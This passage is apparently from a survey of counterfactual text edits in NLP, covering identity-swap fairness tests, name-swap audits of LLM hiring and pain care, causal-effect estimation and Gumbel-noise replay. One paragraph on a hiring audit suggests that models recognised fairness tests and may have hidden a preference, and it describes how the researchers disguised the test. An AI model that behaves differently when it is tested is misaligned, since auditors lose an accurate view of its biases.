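| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

If these five comments are each other's counterfactuals, the original classifier's gap is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94)/4 = 0.78 for "Some people are gay" and 0.42 for "Some people are straight". The formula uses absolute differences, so the gap does not show which group the classifier penalises.

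A classifier can also have a gap of zero and still be bad. The second classifier's input had the same placeholder in place of every identity word on a list, which did not include "Christian". It gives the first four comments the same score, but rates them all as probably toxic. The third classifier did better. Training penalized it for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently. On short, non-toxic comments, this reduced the average gap from 0.140 to 0.002 with almost no effect on overall performance. For identity words left out of the training, however, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the classifier had mostly learned to ignore the particular words used in training.

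### When the swap changes the correct label

"That's so gay" is an insult on many internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that gives both the same label must either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark. Requiring the same label for both can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier may stop recognising abuse aimed at its members.

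Garg and colleagues tried to avoid these pairs by starting from non-toxic comments. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions, whereas most swaps will make a comment harmless if it is toxic only because of the group it mentions. There are exceptions. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when it refers to "white power".

The restriction worked less well in training. A classifier trained on pairs of non-toxic comments also gave nearly equal scores to toxic comments and their swapped versions, reducing the gap from 0.241 to 0.029. It had learned to represent all the identity words in much the same way, which affected every comment containing them. The classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. The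 new classifier corrected the original's errors on only 20 comments, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

A person has to check what the correct label is after the edit, as with a contrast set, but a fairness test can use the edit only if the label has not changed.

### Why word lists fail

A program that swaps words from a list does not adjust the rest of the text. For example, Garg and colleagues pair "Christians go to church" with "Jews go to temple", where two words have to change together. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, extended the lists to change several words at once and to cover nationality, disability and religion. But a list still leaves out any references its compilers didn't think of.

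Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) note in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that a list that replaces "transgender" with "cisgender" turns "transgender athletes" into "cisgender athletes". The new phrase still brings transgender issues to mind, because people usually say just "athletes" when they mean the majority.

Fryer and colleagues instead asked a language model to remove every reference to a group while keeping the label and as much of the meaning as possible. They started from real internet comments of 10 to 45 words. For each comment, at least 80% of earlier annotators had agreed that it mentioned the group, and at most 10% had found it toxic. The model, a version of Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, received a few example rewrites, the comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". It returned up to 16 versions. One version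 changed a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes.

An automatic filter then kept only versions that scored above 0.5 on both BLEU, which compares their wording with the original, and BERTScore, which compares their meaning. A small classifier also had to predict that the version no longer mentioned the group. The program ranked the remaining versions and passed the best one to human raters.

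The raters were three of the researchers. At least two of them assessed each edit without knowing which method had produced it, and the third broke ties. They judged whether the edit was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group even indirectly, and whether it deserved the same label as the original. They also scored its similarity in meaning from 0 to 4. An edit that removed the reference and changed nothing else scored 4, and one that used a similar or neutral term, such as "Christian" or "religion", scored 3. A score of 2 allowed a change of topic or small additions. To count as a good counterfactual, an edit had to pass the first three checks and score at least 2 for similarity.

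For comparison, the researchers deleted listed words, replaced them with words from a list, and used Polyjuice, the general-purpose generator. These are the results for comments about Islam, in percentages of the edits each method produced:

| Method | Fluent | Group no longer mentioned | Same correct label | Good counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 |
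| Replacing words | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| Language model | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 |

Polyjuice failed mainly because it seldom removed the reference to Islam, even when the researchers marked the words to replace. Simple word replacement beat the language model on these comments, but its advantage disappeared for other groups. On comments about Jewish, transgender, and gay, lesbian or bisexual people, replacement produced good counterfactuals 35% to 50% of the time and the language model 36% to 51%, although the researchers tested replacement on only 20 comments per group. The automatic ranking also worsened the language model's results. In about half of the model's failures, one researcher found a plausible version lower in the ranking.

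Fryer and colleagues then used the good counterfactuals to test Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The average toxicity score of comments about Islam fell by 0.08 after word replacement, 0.15 after the language model's edits and 0.17 after deletion. They suggest that the language model's more varied edits reveal problems that replacement misses, but variety cannot be the whole explanation, because deletion is the least varied method and had the largest effect. It may matter more whether the edited comment still mentions a religion. Perspective may associate all religions with toxicity, in which case deleting "Muslim" could lower the score more than replacing it with "Christian". The methods also succeeded on different comments, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

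People can write bad test pairs too. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four collections of sentence pairs meant to reveal stereotypes in NLP systems. It found that the collections often did not make clear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. A difference in a model's output on such a pair is hard to interpret even if both sentences are fluent.

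### Names on job applications

Many recent tests signal a person's group only through a name, a method copied from economists' studies of employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of applicants for real job postings. The two applicants had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a callback. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, and only pairs with two different answers affect the gap:

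$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{b - c}{N}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White name received a callback, $c$ is the number in which only the Black name did, and $N$ is the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs, but many of these changes cancelled out, and the flip rate alone would not have shown which names were favoured.

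None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model.

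*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and another group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names, and their callback rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. That interval excludes an average gap of one percentage point, about what Gao and colleagues found in several recent models, though only Qwen3.5-397B was tested in both studies.

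Nearly identical texts caused a problem in the ranking task. The models always ranked the applicants equally when the four applications differed only in the names. They also did so whenever only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties aren't evidence about race in particular. The models may have recognised a fairness test and hidden a preference, since they called the request a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked openly about its purpose.

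Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by giving the four applicants different qualifications and rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality. The models then identified the request as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. Isolating the effect of a name requires averaging over many of these requests, because the applicants in each one also differ in qualifications. To check the method, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but it was unreliable for very small differences.

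The remaining differences from names were no larger than the 0.11 places an applicant gained by being listed first. A design error also produced a false result in the researchers' check on the wording of the instructions. Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points, but the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

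### How often does the answer change when nothing changes?

Since answers vary between runs, a fairness test also needs a noise floor, the rate at which answers change without any edit. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a medical model changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution about controlled drugs. If swapping a patient's race changed 15% of the controlled-drug decisions, that would be no evidence of bias, because the rate is below the noise floor.

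Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six pain cases they had prepared and 50 written by clinicians. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, with race and sex either stated or signalled by one of two names per group. They compared every version with the White man's version of the same case, using the same random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in rated pain was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less conclusive, because differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible in an earlier part of the study with four models.

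Differences between configurations were much larger. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Care can therefore be very inconsistent across configurations even when each one passes a name-swap test.

Other wording in the prompt can reverse the direction of a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that non-White candidates had an advantage when job advertisements used inclusive language and a disadvantage when the advertisements used language about cultural fit. A test with only one advertisement could therefore show bias in either direction, and averaging the results from both kinds could hide it.

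### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

All these tests compare texts meant to differ only in a person's group. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no such comparison exists for race. If race is a social category that history has created, it affects what everything else about a person means.

Suppose two résumés list the same high school diploma, but one has a Black name and the other a White name. Segregation and neglect have left large average differences between schools in Black and White neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the two diplomas differently. Naming the same mostly White school on both résumés doesn't solve the problem, because attending that school may suggest a different life story for each applicant. Changing only the name therefore doesn't produce two applicants who are alike except for their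 race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, make the same objection to causal definitions like that of Kusner and colleagues. These definitions treat a person's sex or race as a separate variable with effects that a researcher can change one at a time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with asking for the effect of being Catholic apart from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection. These are part of what Catholicism is, so it isn't clear what would remain without them. They argue that the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is likewise part of what sex means in our society. An analysis that holds the choice of department fixed therefore removes part of what it is trying to study.

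They also doubt that a changed decision is enough to prove discrimination. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes do not affect people's schooling, work or standing, so this is not the kind of wrong that discrimination laws address. On this view, a name swap can still be evidence of discrimination, as Kohler-Hausmann accepts, but only together with a moral judgement that the two applicants deserved the same response.

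Garg and colleagues reply that their method changes words in a text, not anyone's identity. This defends the measurement well, because the original classifier gave "gay" and "straight" very different scores in the same sentence, whatever one believes about sexual orientation as a social category. It is a weaker defence of the conclusion that the classifier is unfair, since a model's output might also change with an applicant's hobby, which need not be unfair. Calling the difference unfair requires a judgement that the two texts should receive the same answer, and in asymmetric counterfactuals they should not. A model that passes the test may also still respond to signals of a person's group that the researcher did not change, such as dialect.

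Another reply is that these tests measure the effect of perceived race, not race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that this has become the main view in research on causal inference, and that researchers commonly equate the effect with "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination. If the researchers are right, such studies could establish or defeat a claim in court.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare race to a colour. If a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Changing the object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, but red is still a cause of the pecking. Likewise, a change of race always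 changes some of the features that make up race, such as a name and what people associate with that name.

Researchers then have to state which features they count as part of race. If they count only the name, the right edit replaces "Jamal" with "Greg" and keeps everything else. If they also count having attended Howard University, a historically Black university, the edit has to change the university too. The same model can be judged fair under one edit and unfair under the other, and more testing cannot settle which features belong to race.

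## Estimating causal effects: the consequences of an edit must follow

As with an applicant's race, every edit meant to estimate a causal effect requires deciding what else has to change. For this purpose, a counterfactual is the text that would exist if one fact had been different. Whatever depends on that fact must change with it, however many words this takes, and everything else must stay the same.

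The effect is measured as the change in the model's output, so a bad edit makes the measurement unreliable. If an edit meant to make a review more positive about the service also makes it more positive about the food, the result mixes two effects. If the edit leaves a sentence that no diner would write, the result may not apply to real reviews.

### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's method for working out a counterfactual, which also underlies counterfactual fairness, has three steps. Suppose a reviewer wrote "My wife loved the soup, but the service was slow," and we want to know what he would have written if his wife had hated the soup.

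1. Abduction: infer the background conditions from the text. The staff were slow that evening, and the author writes briefly, mentions the soup first and uses "but" to join praise to a complaint.
2. Action: set the wife's opinion to "hated", whatever caused her real opinion.
3. Prediction: work out the new text from the new opinion and the old background conditions. The service is still slow, but two complaints need "and" between them.

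The result is "My wife hated the soup, and the service was slow." Swapping only "loved" for "hated" skips the third step.

When the causes are numbers, the steps give an exact answer. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use a model with three variables. We can read them as a kitchen's skill $X$, the quality of its soup $Y$ and a diner's satisfaction $Z$:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z$$

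The $U$ terms are background conditions, such as luck with the ingredients, and each averages zero over many evenings. Suppose that on one evening $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$. Then $U_X = 1$, $U_Y = 1$ and $U_Z = -1$. If the soup's quality had been 3, the kitchen's skill would still have been 1, and the diner's satisfaction would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

Averaging satisfaction over other evenings with soup of quality 3 gives a different answer, 4.5, because good soup usually comes from a skilled kitchen, which also pleases diners in other ways.

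### If Oswald had not shot Kennedy

An editor can confuse the same two questions in prose. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues use the example of a text saying that Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and that Lee Harvey Oswald, who likely acted alone, shot him. Suppose an editor must change the text so that Oswald does not shoot. Negating only that clause leaves Kennedy's death unexplained. To repair the text, the editor can keep Kennedy's death, in which case someone else must have shot him, or keep the fact that nobody else was shooting, in which case Kennedy lives.

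Raghavan and colleagues count only the second version as a counterfactual. Let $A = 1$ mean that Oswald shoots, $B = 0$ that Kennedy dies and $C = 0$ that nobody else shoots. The counterfactual text $T$ comes from the distribution

$$P(T_{A=0} \mid A=1,\, B=0,\, C=0)$$

where the subscript stands for an intervention that stops Oswald. The version with another gunman comes from $P(T \mid A=0, B=0)$, which covers texts in which Oswald did not shoot and Kennedy died anyway. They call this version associational, because it reports what usually accompanies the new fact and not what would have followed from it.

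They asked eight language models, in everyday language, to edit 2,377 short scenarios. Each scenario has a list of facts that must change and facts that must stay the same. Words such as "because" and "despite" must also fit the new story, quantities must move in the right direction, and unstated circumstances must remain the same. An edit fails if it contains a single error of any kind. GPT-5.4-Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, and the much smaller Gemma-27B 48.5%.

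The models were especially prone to changing facts that did not depend on the edit. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. Asked what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture. The result is medically plausible but would be useless to a teacher who wanted an example of bad treatment that staff should report. In another scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to the observatory. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the music as the cause of the clear sky.

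The scores are probably too low. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the edits, and three human experts rated 100 of them as a check. The published agreement figures imply that at least two of the three experts accepted 67 of these edits, while the judge accepted only 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the judge being stricter about grammar and having more specialist knowledge. All three experts agreed with one another on only 65 of the 100 edits.

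### Measuring an effect with edited reviews

To estimate a causal effect, researchers need many such edits and a model to run on them. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote each one as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else had stayed the same. They could make an opinion positive or negative, or remove it. Five other workers labelled the opinions in each text, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

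In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The "but" becomes "and", as in the coherent rewrite of the soup review. The workers had no limit on edit distance, and the normalised distances of their edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so some workers replaced most of a review.

If $f(x)$ is the model's output, the effect of the change on one review is

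$$\text{effect}(x, x') = f(x') - f(x)$$

and the average effect over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model predicts four stars for the review with the rude waiter and five for the one with the friendly waiter. The effect of better service on the prediction is +1 star. If the same kind of edit raises the prediction for a second review from two stars to four and leaves a third at three, the average effect is (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1 star. Dropping the third edit because the prediction didn't change would raise the estimate to 1.5 stars.

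People also rated every text, so Abraham and colleagues could compare how an edit changes a model's ratings with how it changes people's ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an opinion goes from negative to positive.

| Opinion changed | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

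Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. BERT ranks the four effects in the same order as people do, but it reacts about 45% more strongly than people to service and 37% more strongly to ambiance.

They built the collection mainly to test methods that estimate these effects without seeing the edited review. As a very simple baseline, they picked another real review with the opinions that the edited one should have, and took the model's output on that review as $f(x')$. None of the six published methods they tested did better overall, and only two matched the baseline on any of the three error measures.

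### Letting a language model write or find the counterfactual

Human edits are expensive, so *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to write the edits instead. The prompt names the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed, which the researchers take from a diagram of what they believe causes what.

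The concepts held fixed are confounders, which influence both the concept under study and the outcome. For example, an expensive restaurant may have both better food and better service. The editor should not hold fixed a mediator, through which the concept affects the outcome, unless the researcher wants only the effect that bypasses it. The editor also should not hold fixed anything that the concept and the outcome both cause.

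In the soup review, the word "but" is a mediator between the wife's opinion and the shortcut model's answer, so the coherent rewrite and the bare swap give different results. Both are correct, because the rewrite measures the total effect of the opinion on this model and the swap measures only the direct effect, which is zero.

Gat and colleagues' other approach, matching, is up to 1,000 times faster because it searches existing reviews instead of writing new ones. For the review with the rude waiter, a good match is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". It shares only the word "and" with the original, but it expresses the same opinions of the food and ambiance and a better opinion of the service. To find such matches, the researchers trained a model to embed a review close to its ChatGPT-written counterfactuals and far from edits that changed the wrong concept.

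Each method's error is the distance between its estimated effect and the effect from CEBaB's human-written edits. The table averages three distance measures over five classifiers. The last column uses the average of ten edits or matches per review.

| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
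| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained embeddings | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted opinions only | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits were much better than matches. T5's small lead over ChatGPT is harder to interpret, because T5 was trained on CEBaB's human edits and part of its lead may come from imitating their style. Matching seems to do worse because it lacks good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written edits to the reviews it could choose from, its error fell to 0.09.

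They also give a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. An explanation method should at least rank effects correctly, so if it ranks service above noise, service should have the larger effect. They prove that approximate counterfactuals meet this condition, while a method that uses only correlations can fail when there is a hidden confounder. The proof equates the model's average output on the approximate counterfactuals with its average output under a true intervention, so it does not cover edits that change the wrong things.

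### Replaying a model's random choices

Researchers can only guess at the background conditions behind a restaurant review, but they know nearly everything about how a language model produces text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, treat these draws as the background conditions. They save the draws, change a word and have the model regenerate the rest of the text with the same draws.

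This requires a sampler that separates chance from calculation. Theirs picks the token with the highest total of log probability and noise:

$$t_i = \arg\max_{t}\;\bigl[\log p_i(t) + u_i(t)\bigr]$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at step $i$, and $u_i(t)$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the sampler picks each token with exactly its probability. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and noise values 0.3 and 0.5. Adding each token's log-probability to its noise gives −0.21 for A and −0.42 for B, so the sampler picks A. If an earlier edit raises A's probability to 0.7, the same noise gives −0.06 and −0.70, and the sampler still picks A. If the edit lowers A's probability to 0.5, the totals are −0.39 and −0.19, and the sampler picks B. In general, when the noise is unchanged, another token can replace the original only if its probability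 has risen relative to the original's. This property is called counterfactual stability.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When "purple" replaces "blue" and the model continues with fresh noise, it thanks the user for asking. When it continues with the original noise, it says that purple is the colour of lavender.

Here, a counterfactual is close to the original if it is generated with the same random sampling noise. Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island, sees the gold vanish and ends up alone. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve and replayed the noise, the story began the same way, but Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. This is a poor counterfactual by edit distance but the right one by their definition, and it shows that the name affected the plot. Across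 4,000 edited responses, replayed noise still gave continuations closer to the originals than fresh noise did.

The method can also detect effects that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the records with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

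Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, change the model instead of the text. They want to know how a particular existing sentence would have turned out under the changed model, but sampling from that model would only produce new sentences. They don't need to have saved the random noise used to sample the original sentence, because they can infer it. For each token, they draw noise values at random from those under which the original model would have chosen that token.

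One of their tests used a version of GPT2-XL altered to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences from the original model, all placing the museum in Paris, and replayed them with the altered model. The museum moved to Rome in 54.6% of the sentences and stayed in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

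Ravfogel and colleagues regard such changes as a fault, since an ideal edit would change only the museum's location. But if the Louvre were in Rome, a pope would be a more likely founder than a Frenchman. The new founder may be a side effect of the edit or a proper consequence of it, and we cannot tell which from the replay alone. Their test on unrelated sentences avoids this problem, because the edit should not have changed continuations of Wikipedia openings at all. In that test, 10% to 15% of the text changed.

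*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2025) starts with a change to a model's internal representation, such as removing information about gender. It describes how to turn the altered representation back into text, so that a researcher can read what the alteration did.

### Replayed noise in the classroom

Inferred noise also works on text that a person wrote, if a language model can stand in for the writer. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show students a better version of their own work. It infers the noise under which Llama 3.1 8B would have written a student's text, then prompts the model for a higher-scoring version and reuses the noise, multiplied by a number $\beta$ that controls how closely the new version follows the old one.

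The table compares three ways of using the same model on school pupils' summaries and on essays by learners of English. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised character-level edit distance. Score agreement measures how closely an automatic marker's score matches the intended score, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: score agreement | Essays: similarity | Essays: score agreement |
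|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for minimal edits | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Training on scored student work, fresh noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Same training, replayed noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Most of the improvement in score agreement came from training. Replaying the noise made the new versions more similar to the originals, but it reduced score agreement slightly on summaries and substantially on essays.

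Four English teachers then each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, one from the full method and one from the minimal-edit prompt. Both rewrites aimed for the top score, and the automatic marker rated them about equally. The teachers judged the full method's rewrite closer to the student's work in 64 comparisons and the minimal edit closer in 39, with 97 ties. They found the full method's rewrite more useful in 88 comparisons and the minimal edit more useful in 78, which was not a significant difference.

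Teachers' judgments of similarity and usefulness were correlated. When teachers found the replayed version more similar, they preferred it for teaching by 47 to 16. In the other comparisons, they preferred the minimal edit by 62 to 41. Teachers may value similarity, as McNichols and colleagues conclude, or a teacher who liked one version may have rated it higher on everything.

Students plan and revise, but the model standing in for them writes one token at a time. The counterfactuals therefore show what the model would have written, and McNichols and colleagues do not claim to recover what the student would have written.

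Even for a model's own text, the counterfactual depends on the sampler. Another common sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 and the point is 0.41, which falls on B. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, the same point falls on A, even though B's probability rose more than A's. The Gumbel sampler would have kept B. Both samplers pick each token with the same long-run frequency, so we cannot tell from ordinary output which counterfactual is right. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel sampler by its long use in models of human choice, and Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the value of counterfactual stability depends on the application.

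### Changing the past instead of breaking a law

Pearl's second step gives a fact a new value without a cause, which philosophers call a small miracle. A backtracking counterfactual avoids this by keeping the causal laws as they are and changing the background conditions just enough to bring about the new fact.

The review "The place was packed and the service was slow" can be edited in two ways to make the service quick. Pearl's method gives "The place was packed, but the service was quick". A backtracking editor asks what could have made the service quick and may write "The place was half empty and the service was quick". The second version is more natural, but it cannot isolate the effect of service on a model because it also changes the crowd.

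Backtracking also allows several answers. In the kitchen example, soup of quality 3 could come from better luck with the ingredients, in which case the diner's satisfaction is 3, as before. It could come from a more skilled kitchen, in which case satisfaction is 4, because skill also pleases the diner directly. If luck and skill each account for half of the improvement, satisfaction is 3.5. To choose among these possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues give more weight to background conditions $u^*$ that are close to the real ones $u$, for example by

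$$P_B(u^* \mid u) \propto \exp\left[-d(u^*, u)\right]$$

where the researcher chooses the distance $d$.

People use both readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which participants backtracked more when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. In one of Raghavan and colleagues' scenarios, steel with too much carbon becomes brittle and breaks. When asked to rewrite the text as if the steel had not broken, Claude Opus 4.7 gave it a normal carbon content. The benchmark counts this as an error, but it is a sensible backtracking answer. The requests are mostly worded as what "would have happened", which favours Pearl's reading, so marking the answer wrong is fair under the benchmark's rules, but it is weaker evidence that the model misunderstands what makes steel break.

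The distinction also affects explanations of decisions. Wachter and colleagues explain a loan decision by changing the applicant's income and keeping every other fact the same, which fits neither reading. If the applicant really earns $5,000 more, their savings may grow as well, and the bank's model may respond to both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that advice on what to change should trace the effects of the change forward, as Pearl's method does, but they see promise in backtracking for explaining decisions more generally.

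### When nobody knows what caused the text

All of this assumes the editor knows which parts of a text depend on which. Gat and colleagues concede that a true counterfactual requires the complete process that generated the text, which nobody has for real reviews. Backtracking requires somewhat less, because the editor needs to know which outcomes follow from which background conditions, but not whether, say, the crowd caused the slow service or both had a common cause. For the same reason, backtracking cannot reveal which is true.

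Even in short, invented texts, people can disagree about what follows from an edit. Raghavan and colleagues removed scenarios with unclear causes, but one disputable scenario remains. In it, someone going to a temple for a morning ceremony hears that parking nearby fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. When asked for a version with plenty of parking all morning, GPT-5.4-Pro had the person leave after sunrise. The benchmark counts this as wrong because the ceremony is still in the morning, but many readers would think the person left early because of the parking.

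The soup review has similar gaps. A wife who hated the soup might have sent it back, and the wait for another dish might have made the service seem even slower. An editor should make the complaint about the service harsher only if they believe this. Gat and colleagues' prompts at least state which concepts the editor must hold fixed, so another researcher can dispute the choice and measure the effect again. CEBaB's crowdworkers had to judge for themselves what would follow from an edit. The people who checked their work confirmed that the intended opinion had changed, which is easier to establish than whether the diner would have written the rest of the review.

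## One pool of counterfactuals for every use

In the uses described so far, researchers decide what a counterfactual has to achieve and then write or search for one that achieves it. Wu and colleagues reversed this order with Polyjuice, a generator that produces a varied pool of edits without being given the task or the label. Researchers then select the edits that suit their purpose.

The rewrites of the soup review, for example, could all belong to one pool, and each researcher would select a different one.

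The main argument for the pool is that specialised generators miss useful edits. Suppose a classifier labels "It is great for kids" as positive. If it also labels "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one" as positive, a search for edits that change the prediction would discard both sentences, even though the classifier has misread them. People who edit by hand also miss useful edits. Wu and colleagues expect them to think of "not great" but perhaps not of "no one". An analyst who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model also can't say in advance which label change to look for.

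The pool still has to meet some general standards. Wu and colleagues ask for edits that are fluent and close to the original text because, according to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people imagining how things might have gone prefer small changes that could easily have happened. Wu and colleagues also ask for edits that are diverse and controllable, because different users care about different parts of a text.

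### Control codes and blanks

A user steers Polyjuice with a control code, a word that names the kind of edit. The table shows the eight codes applied to "A dog is embraced by the woman".

| Code | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| negation | A negation appears or disappears | A dog is not embraced by the woman |
| quantifier | The number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman |
| shuffle | Phrases move or trade places | A woman is embraced by the dog |
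| lexical | One word or noun phrase | A dog is attacked by the woman |
| resemantic | A short phrase, within the same sentence structure | A dog is wrapped in a blanket |
| insert | A short phrase appears | A dog is embraced by the little woman |
| delete | A short phrase disappears | A dog is embraced |
| restructure | The grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman |

The user can also put blanks in the sentence to show where the edit should go. Given "It is [blank] great for kids" and the negation code, Polyjuice should fill the blank with "not". If the user supplies only the original sentence, Polyjuice chooses the code and the blanks.

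Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Many pairs came from existing collections, including Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews, and the researchers found others in ordinary datasets. A program compared the grammar of the two sentences in each pair and assigned a code for the type of change. If there were several changes, it used the code for the one that most affected the meaning. The researchers then blanked out different amounts of the second sentence, from only the changed words to the whole sentence, which gave 657,144 training examples. GPT-2 learned to generate the missing words from the original sentence, the code and the sentence with blanks.

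The codes work only some of the time. In a test with 300 prompts per code, the researchers counted a success if at least one of the three best outputs showed the requested change. The negation code raised the success rate from 5% to 47%, and the quantifier code from 50% to 56%. Some requests were impossible, such as shuffling "the movie is good". Depending on the dataset, crowdworkers rated 76% to 86% of the edits as probably written by a native speaker.

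### Four uses, four selection rules

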